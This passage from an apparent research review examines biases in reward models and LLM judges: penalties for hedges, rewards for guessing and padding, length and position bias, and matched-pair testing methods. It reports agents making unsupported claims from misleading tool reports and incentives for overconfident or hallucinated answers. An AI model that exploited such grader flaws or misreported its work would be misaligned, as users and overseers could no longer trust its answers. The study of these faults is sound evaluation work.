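| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 6.0 |
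| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 2.9 |

All six reviewers scored the hedged version below the original. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident version significantly above the original, and two others scored it significantly below. The differences in average score are mostly modest, but they can change which papers are accepted near a cut-off. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. The preference was about as strong when Macharla Vasu and colleagues shortened the review instructions.

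However, the comparison is uneven because the rewriting added more hedges than strengtheners. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 strengtheners per thousand, up from 1.9. The larger change in the hedged versions' wording could produce a larger change in their scores. The hedged versions also did somewhat worse on an automatic test of factual consistency with the originals, so some of the rewriting may have weakened the claims themselves.

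A further experiment varied hedges and strengtheners separately and tested three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered all three reviewers' scores. Removing the added strengtheners significantly lowered only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding strengtheners to the hedged version lowered scores further, so strong words did not make up for the hedges. A program inserted these words by rule, so clumsy phrasing may explain part of the drops after hedges or strengtheners were added.

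### Reward models and the ideal ordering

A verifier shouldn't simply ignore hedges. If an answer is wrong, a hedge at least warns the reader, and if it is right, the hedge makes it a little less useful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, turn this into an ordering that a reward model should follow on questions it can handle:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong),

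where r is the reward. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 (invented values), and a policy has probability p of being right. A direct answer earns p on average, and a hedged one earns 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The hedged answer earns more whenever p is below 0.5, so the policy does best by hedging when it is more likely to be wrong than right. It can't earn a high reward by hedging everything, because a direct right answer still scores more than a hedged one.

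Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that began "The answer is". They tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The reward models usually scored direct correct answers above hedged correct ones, as the first part of the ordering requires, but they violated the other two parts.

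When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the direct one higher than the hedged one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged answer higher in only 0.7% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the question set. In the one exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options.

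A hedge could also make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. When the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, ranging from 9.4 to 30.6. On school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

This penalty depended little on whether the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a direct right answer to a hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain right and wrong answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them incorrectly. Removing an internal direction associated with hedging greatly reduced the penalty, so the reward models were not simply unable to score hedged answers well.

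### Stated confidence levels

In a separate test of stated confidence, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the reward model had picked the right answer among the options. A correlation of 1 would mean that the label perfectly tracked the reward model's success, and 0 would mean no relationship.

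The correlations ranged from 0.001 for an older reward model to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the reward for a label was a poor guide to whether the reward model could answer the question. These correlations don't show that "high" always earns more. Because the labels were attached to right answers, the experiment also didn't measure how far a "high" label would raise the score of a wrong answer. Developers who want a policy to state its confidence would need to test that case separately.

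### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

This wording doesn't affect the score when a checker extracts only the final answer, but guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know", because a wrong answer loses no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks grade this way, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

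The incentive to guess remains even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so its expected score is still higher than the zero given for "I don't know". The same grading rewards specific answers, since "30 September" can match a reference date while "sometime in autumn" usually can't. An answer can therefore claim too much without containing any strengthener.

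Charging for mistakes changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% with λ = 1, as in Zhu and colleagues' scheme for medical claims, and 75% with λ = 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such a confidence target in the instructions, so that the model being tested knows when to answer.

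Another option is to give partial credit for declining to answer. If "I don't know" scores *a* and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only when *p* is greater than *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If *a* were too high, the model would score better by declining even questions it could probably answer.

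Both schemes change when a model answers but not how it words its answers. An LLM judge that penalises hedges also gives the model an incentive to drop them. At the acceptance rates in EMBER, GPT-4o would accept an answer with a 50% chance of being right about 55% of the time if it were plain and 43% of the time if it contained a hedge. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 74% and 30%. For every judge in the EMBER table except GPT-4-turbo, dropping the hedge raises the expected score however likely the answer is to be right.

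### Claims of having checked

Few studies directly test self-certification. The closest evidence comes from studies of cues that make an answer look trustworthy without adding support for it. Earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references swayed both LLM and human judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

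Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had LLM judges compare pairs of summaries shown with no labels, true labels naming the kind of system that wrote each summary, swapped labels, or credible-looking badges that carried no information. Labels and badges substantially affected the judges' decisions or the reasons they gave. Confidence cues also shifted verdicts when the two summaries were identical. The effect was much weaker when the judge had to write down evidence for each criterion, with passages from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This supports the concern about self-certification only indirectly, because the badges appeared beside the summaries, while a self-certifying answer claims in its own text that someone checked the facts.

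For agents, a natural defence is to compare the claim with a record of what the agent did. A verifier can then reject "I searched the archive" if the record contains no search. But the record may also overstate what happened. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One search tool returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although 4,772 documents matched. Another reported "Searched the FULL text", although it had stopped after a million characters.

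Jeffries built 40 test cases from four kinds of misleading report, then wrote a clear version of each report that included the missing information. Three language-model agents answered questions from one version or the other, five times per case. Separately, three verifiers judged whether each version of the report supported a prepared false answer. Each cell below gives the figure for the misleading report, then the figure for the clear one. The agents' figures leave out eight cases that Jeffries used to develop the grading rules.

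| What the misleading report left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim | False answers that verifiers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool searched | 100%, 8% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| That the list of results was incomplete | 62%, 0% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100%, 20% | 30 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100%, 94% | 18 of 30, 14 of 30 |

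For the first three kinds of omission, the misleading reports made agents claim more and made verifiers accept the false claims. Clearer labels hardly helped with identifiers. When agents were asked for the number of a page scan but the report contained only a document number, they usually gave the document number. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce that distinction by checking the type of each identifier.

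Better instructions helped verifiers only when they also had the missing facts. In a control experiment, Jeffries tested verifiers on 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading tool reports about search limits or incomplete results. Verifiers accepted the answers in 96% of verdicts when asked whether the report supported the answer and in 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. Supplying the missing facts reduced acceptance to 61% under the first question and to zero under the second. A verifier that checks only whether an answer matches the tool's report can therefore approve a false claim even when it performs that check correctly.

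These results show what misleading reports can do, but not how often they occur, because Jeffries chose cases from known faults. The agents also had no chance to search again. The clear reports combined new facts with instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, which at least one misleading report had permitted. The improvement therefore reflects the whole change in wording, and some of it may come from the instructions rather than the facts.

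### How human readers respond

People who have a reference answer seem to judge correctness without much regard to tone. In EMBER, nine people judged 100 of the factual answers, with three people judging each version. They were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and the strengthened answers, and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones. The sample is small, but these people differed sharply from the LLM judges that rejected right answers for containing a hedge.

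Readers without a reference have to decide whether to trust the answer at all. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* studied this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the opening contained a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty), they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

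To estimate the resulting harm, the researchers multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = share of strengthened replies that readers rely on × share of strengthened replies that are wrong.

For GPT-4o, this calculation gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. It combines readers' choices on geography questions with the model's errors on a separate academic test, so the results are rough estimates of risk rather than observed error rates.

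Earlier work cited in the study found that people relied on plain answers even more than on strengthened ones. They relied less on answers containing a hedge, which is sensible when they can't check the answer themselves. But if people also reward a confident tone when they compare answers for a preference dataset, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour certainty whether or not the answer is right. The study cites this as one proposed explanation for overconfident models.

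The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. A verifier that counted hedges would reward the Japanese replies for caution that their readers partly ignored.

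## Testing a verifier with matched pairs of answers

A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, such as length or expressed confidence. If a verifier regularly scores the padded version higher, padding is the likely reason. Comparing unmatched answers doesn't support this conclusion, because a longer answer often contains more of what the question needs.

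*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models' summaries of 200 science articles. Four LLM judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57% of the time. Length clearly mattered, but cutting a summary can also remove facts, so the two figures don't show how much of the original preference was a mistake.

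### Writing the versions

The test starts with questions like those the verifier will score in use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The questions' subjects matter because a bias can vary between them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much LLM judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 on mathematics questions and 0.25 on creative writing.

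The tester then writes several versions of each answer. The invented examples below answer the question "What is the capital of Australia, and why isn't it Sydney?"

| Version | Text | Score it should get |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Canberra. Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, and Canberra was a compromise. | |
| Expanded | The capital city of Australia is Canberra. Sydney wanted to be the capital, and Melbourne wanted to be the capital too, so Canberra was a compromise between the two. | No higher than the baseline |
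| Truncated | Canberra. | Lower |
| Hedged | I think it's Canberra. Sydney and Melbourne may both have wanted to be the capital, and Canberra was possibly a compromise. | Slightly lower |
| Strengthened | It's definitely Canberra. Sydney and Melbourne undoubtedly both wanted to be the capital, and Canberra was certainly a compromise. | No higher than the baseline |

The truncated version is a control, because without it a verifier that gave every text the same score would seem free of length bias. A test of how confidence affects scores needs wrong answers as well as right ones, as in EMBER's hedged and strengthened pairs, because a hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer.

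### Rewriting the baseline

Language models usually write the altered versions, which creates a second difference within each pair. A model told to lengthen an answer may also tidy its grammar or add its own favourite phrases. If the baseline is the untouched original, then

measured difference = effect of length + effect of rewriting.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting, a tester can have the same model shorten the expanded version again and use the result as the baseline, so that the model has rewritten both texts. Suppose extra length adds 0.1 points to a score and the rewriter's polish adds 0.3 (invented figures). The expanded version then scores 0.4 points higher than the original, but only 0.1 higher than the rewritten baseline. The correction is exact only if two rounds of rewriting affect the score as much as one.

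*RATE* (2024) applied this double rewriting to reward models and found that the estimates, including those for length, differed significantly from those obtained with a single rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for every feature they tested.

### Checking that only one feature changed

Language models don't exactly follow instructions to change only one thing about an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. In their printed example, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. It also says that people "may experience" the benefits. The two answers therefore differ in information and confidence as well as length.

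The padding prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* is stricter because it requires redundant sentences and forbids new information. One padded solution to a puzzle about prices keeps to the facts but strengthens the conclusion from "Therefore, the pen costs $1" to "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". In Soumik's test set, 16 of the 50 supposed expansions were shorter than the originals.

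The tester can count words to find failed expansions, list the claims in each version to find changes in information, and count hedges and strengtheners to find changes in confidence. The tester should also check formatting, because four of the five judges Soumik tested preferred formatted text by 0.40 to 0.76, enough to outweigh many length effects. Failed pairs should be discarded before the tester looks at the verifier's scores, so that the scores can't influence which pairs remain.

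### Swapping positions

A reward model scores each version separately, but an LLM judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. The judge should therefore see each pair twice, in opposite orders. This bias is especially likely to affect matched pairs because the versions are so alike that the judge has little else to distinguish them.

In Zarei and colleagues' test with length-controlled summaries, judges that had to choose a winner picked the same position in both orders, and so contradicted themselves, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. The two verdicts on a pair can combine in four ways.

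| Verdicts in the two orders | What they indicate |
|---|---|
| The same answer twice | A consistent preference |
| The same position twice | A reversal caused by position |
| A tie once and an answer once | A partial disagreement |
| A tie twice | A stable tie |

Allowing ties and adding a reflection step reduced the total number of reversals and partial disagreements by 44% to 65% in every combination of judge and layout that the researchers tried. Reporting these disagreements is better than converting them all into ties. Soumik found that converting them lowered every judge's accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky pairs with one clearly better answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

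Repeating a pair in the same order can't replace swapping the order, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were highly consistent across repeats but strongly biased by position. The Qwen model preferred the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons.

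Repetition is still useful for measuring chance. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* sends each unaltered prompt twice and calculates

excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by simple repetition.

If padding changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and rerunning the judge on unchanged answers changes 3%, the excess is 9 percentage points. Without subtracting the 3%, an inconsistent judge would look biased.

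### Skew, miscalibration and signed bias

Once the verifier has scored the pairs, the simplest summary is how often it prefers the altered version. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this the skew rate. For a reward model R and N pairs,

Δ = R(altered version) − R(baseline),

skew rate = number of pairs with Δ > 0 ÷ N.

For an LLM judge, the count is of pairs in which it picks the altered version. A skew rate of 50% isn't necessarily the right target. If people mostly dislike the padded versions, a good verifier should choose them less than half the time. The next step is therefore to show the same pairs to people and compare:

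miscalibration rate = number of pairs where the verifier and the human majority choose differently ÷ N.

Miscalibration here means that the verifier disagrees with people, not that a model's stated confidence fails to match its accuracy. The difference between the verifier's skew rate and people's is the minimum rate of disagreement. If a verifier prefers the longer version in 60 out of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 34, they disagree on at least 26 pairs. They may disagree on many more, because the 34 pairs in which people prefer the longer version may not all be among the verifier's 60.

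Soumik uses a measure that allows for ties:

signed bias score = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer version − share where it prefers the shorter.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a preference for length. If there are no ties, it equals 2 × skew rate − 1, so a skew rate of 60% gives a score of +0.20. On truncated pairs, where the better answer is known, the tester can instead calculate selection error, which Arunkumar and colleagues measured before training against their damaged verifiers.

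All these measures count choices and ignore how far the score moved, which loses information if the score will serve as a reward. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. With four kinds of irrelevant cue, including emotional tone and fake citations, the typical model kept the same choice but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. A tester should therefore record the average value of Δ as well as the skew rate.

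### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs and prefers the longer version in 60%, the shorter in 20% and neither in 20%. The signed bias score b is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Its standard error is

√[(0.60 + 0.20 − b²) ÷ 50] = √(0.64 ÷ 50) = 0.113,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±0.22. The true bias could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.18 to 0.62, so the test shows that the judge favours length but leaves the strength of the preference very uncertain. With the same shares, a margin of ±0.10 takes about 250 pairs, and one of ±0.05 takes nearly 1,000. Swapping positions doubles the number of verdicts but not the number of pairs, because two verdicts on one pair are not independent.

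Some tests are much smaller. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining reward models, which includes a quick check for several biases. The check reports Cohen's d, an average difference in score divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call a value of 0.8 large. For confident wording, it gave −2.08 for a Skywork reward model and +2.40 for another called ArmoRM. Each figure comes from only two pairs, so together they are weak evidence that the first model penalises confidence and the second rewards it.

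Even if confident wording had no effect, two score differences would have the same sign half the time. Dividing their average by their standard deviation makes the result even less reliable, because two values give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. Differences of 1.0 and 1.2 average 1.1 and give a d of 7.8, while differences of 0.2 and 2.0 also average 1.1 but give a d of 0.86. For repetition, the library had only one pair, so there was no variation to divide by and the result was infinite.

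The length check used three pairs and gave −1.13 for the Skywork model, which would suggest that it scores long answers lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, including this one, on many more pairs, and on average the four scored the longer version higher. Nadaf says the built-in checks are unsuitable for statistical claims and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many pairs and calculating intervals by repeatedly resampling them. That would mean roughly 20 to 90 pairs per feature. With the shares in the example above, the margin would still be ±0.35 with 20 pairs and ±0.17 with 90.

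A large test has the opposite problem, since it can detect biases too small to matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* therefore calls a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 percentage points. To check that an excess isn't due to chance, it also shuffles, within each question, which verdict counts as the repeat and which as the response to the altered prompt. If the alteration has no effect, the shuffled data should often give an excess as large as the real one.

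### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the full procedure to five features of language-model answers: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges. Three people chose between the versions in each pair. The researchers made these choices themselves for vagueness, which they tested on questions about language-processing research.

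The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. The reward models favored lists most often, in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was 12.6% for lists and over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

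The sycophancy results show why a test needs to measure both the skew rate and the rate of disagreement with people. The reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, so the skew rate alone did not reveal a problem, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. The LLM judges had a more obvious problem. They chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

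Some of the conflict must come from the human choices, which were inconsistent. The study scores agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote. Agreement on the length pairs averaged 71.9%, below the 75% expected if three people picked at random between two answers. The majority vote on any single length pair is therefore weak evidence of which version is better. The overall preference for shorter versions is more reliable because it is based on 89 pairs with a clear majority.

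Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This suggests that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data, as they did with length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

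### Retraining on matched pairs

The same method can supply training data to reduce a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and told GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to score the chosen answer above the altered one. They used 1,000 such examples for length. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

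| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For lists, the reward models were already close to people's preferences before the training, which overcorrected them.

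The length result is less encouraging than the drop in skew suggests. Retraining moved about 15% of choices from the longer version to the shorter, yet conflict with people fell by only 3.4 points. If all the changes went in that direction, about 9% of choices changed to agree with people and about 6% changed to disagree with them. The reward models may have learned to penalize length in general, even in pairs where people preferred the longer text, though the human choices were noisy and the intervals wide, so other explanations are possible. Adding truncated pairs, in which the longer answer should win, to the training data would be an obvious way to discourage a general length penalty, but the study didn't try it.

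GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test versions from similar instructions, so the results don't show whether the remedy works on padding from another source. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models to see whether its answers contained less padding.

### Length bias in five LLM judges

Soumik's length test uses both expanded and truncated answers. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178 words that were meant to add no facts. For 25 other pairs, a program cut detailed answers from an average of 485 words to 182, removing real content. The table gives the results with a basic prompt. Its last column shows the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, from Norman and colleagues' test of the same five models on ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set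 of comparisons.

| Judge | Signed bias towards expanded answers | Accuracy on truncated pairs | Correlation on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

The bias scores depend on which text was actually longer. One passage in Soumik's paper says that all five judges preferred the shorter version, but this contradicts the paper's length-based figures, reported above. Length had been confused with position in an earlier calculation, an easy mistake because 16 expansions were shorter than their originals.

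High accuracy on truncated pairs is weak evidence by itself that a judge notices missing content, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 1.00. It is stronger evidence for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favour the longer text when the extra words were filler. Llama and the two Gemini models may also notice missing content, but a preference for length alone would produce much the same accuracy.

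With 50 pairs, Claude's result of −0.12 does not establish that it prefers shorter answers. If a fifth of its verdicts were ties, the margin of error would be about ±0.25. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is too large to attribute to chance.

The result also depends on the prompt. When Soumik had the judges reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A test with a simplified prompt could therefore miss a length bias that appears in use.

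Low correlations on one collection of answers, such as those in the last column, don't rule out length bias. Norman and colleagues found values below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including models released in early 2026, and concluded that verbosity bias was small. But Llama has one of the lowest correlations and the highest bias score in the table. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, so a preference for padding in some comparisons can be offset by others in which the shorter answer is better. The correlation also depends on which answers are judged. GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.010 in this study, but it was also among the judges of the uncontrolled summaries, where the average was about 0.25.

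### Judges from 2026

Newer judges seem to have moved from rewarding padding to penalising it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 500 questions in mathematics and science. Each question had two answers written to be correct, one clearer and more coherent than the other. The researchers padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another.

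Both tests are necessary because a judge biased towards padding picks the wrong answer when the worse one is padded, while a judge biased against padding does so when the better one is padded. The benchmark the study builds on padded only the worse answer, so a bias against padding would improve a judge's score.

When the better answer was padded, all five judges met the study's definition of bias: the rate at which they switched to the worse answer exceeded chance by clearly more than the 5-point threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the newer judges penalised it despite an instruction in the prompt not to let length influence their evaluation. The newer judges were also much less sensitive to answer position, with an excess of at most 6 points, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

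Whether the penalty is a fault depends on what readers would choose. Padding makes an answer worse, and some people may prefer a short, slightly muddled solution to a clear but long-winded one. The study didn't collect human choices on the padded pairs, so its results show that the judges penalize padding but not whether they penalize it too much. The padding may also have made the better answers less clear. Training a policy against one of these judges would discourage padding, but the policy might also learn to leave out explanation that readers need if the judge penalizes it as padding.

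## Finding padding in an individual answer

Matched pairs show whether a verifier tends to reward padding, but a developer may also need to know whether a particular answer is padded. Usually the developer has no unpadded version to compare it with, so they have to estimate what the question requires. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that take the fewest resources.

| Method | What it requires | What it finds | What it misses |
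|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | A normal length for this kind of question | Unusually long answers | Surplus points in an answer of normal length |
| Repetition and compressibility | Only the text | Repeated phrases | Repetition in new words, vague text |
| Relevant claims per hundred words | A person or model to list and sort the claims | Vague text, irrelevant facts | Surplus facts wrongly marked as relevant |
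| Deletion test | A shortened version, a check of its content and two scorings | Removable text that raised the score | Padding left in the shortened version |
| Comparison of independent answers | Several answers and a model to compare them | Answers that lose or distort information | True details that nobody needs |

### Length compared with a norm

A word count is informative only if the developer knows how long a good answer of that kind usually is. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research questions, the experts' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Most of the extra length in the agents' answers came from headings, background law, unneeded citation detail and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points.

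Even so, a strict word limit would have penalized some of the best models. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, apparently because the stronger models happened to be wordier. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, still nearly twice the experts' length.

Good answers make a better norm than current model outputs, because outputs keep getting longer and a norm based on them would soon include that growth. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models.

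Short text can also contain padding. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a length penalty, and the model's reasoning became the shortest of any version compared. But the paper's measure of reasoning written for show, after the model had in effect settled on an answer, rose from 0.267 to 0.374. An answer of ordinary length can also contain surplus reasons, as the access-control explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment did.

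### YapBench

YapBench, the test set that Borisov and colleagues built from questions with an obvious short answer, gives each question its own norm. The score for one answer is

YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer),

with both lengths in characters. For the capital of Australia, the minimal answer "Canberra" has 8 characters. The padded answer that begins "Great question!" has 193, so its YapScore is 185. The answer "Sydney" scores 0 because the measure ignores correctness.

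Borisov and colleagues chose easy questions so that correctness would rarely matter, but extra text can introduce mistakes. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury. It then added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, even though it gave diameters of 2,377 km for Pluto and 4,879 km for Mercury.

The 304 prompts fall into three categories. Sixty are empty or unclear, such as "42" or "help", and need only a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories, so a few extremely long answers have little effect. The results from January 2026 cover 76 models, including these:

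| Model | YapIndex | Unclear prompts | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date explained little of the variation (a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models). Excess length also varied sharply between categories within a single model. GPT-5 added less to factual answers than any other model, but it typically wrote 272.5 extra characters in reply to an unclear prompt. Gemini 3 Flash answered the prompt "42" with passages on the element molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie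 Robinson and the angle of rainbows.

Turning on reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the visible answer. It lowered DeepSeek V3.2's index from 426.2 to 215 and raised Qwen Plus's from 267.3 to 800.3. Borisov and colleagues sent every prompt without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally gives its model), so the same models may be terser or wordier in products.

The method works for an individual answer only if someone has written the minimal answer. Writing one is easy for a question about a capital city and much harder for a legal question, where experts may disagree about what a sufficient answer includes. Borisov and colleagues removed or rewrote prompts that caused such disagreements.

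### Longer answers from unsure models

An unusually long answer may also be a sign that the model was unsure. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues named this behaviour verbosity compensation and compared it to human hesitation. They asked 14 models short-answer questions, told them to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could, and counted any response over three tokens as verbose. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose responses, 13.62%. GPT-4o's rate was 50.40% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts.

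The verbose responses were usually worse. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, here the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. On questions about research papers, recall averaged 62.8% for concise responses and 42.4% for verbose ones. Across all five datasets the gap averaged about 12 percentage points, even though extra words cannot lower recall. There were exceptions, including Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA, where recall was 9.4 points higher for verbose responses.

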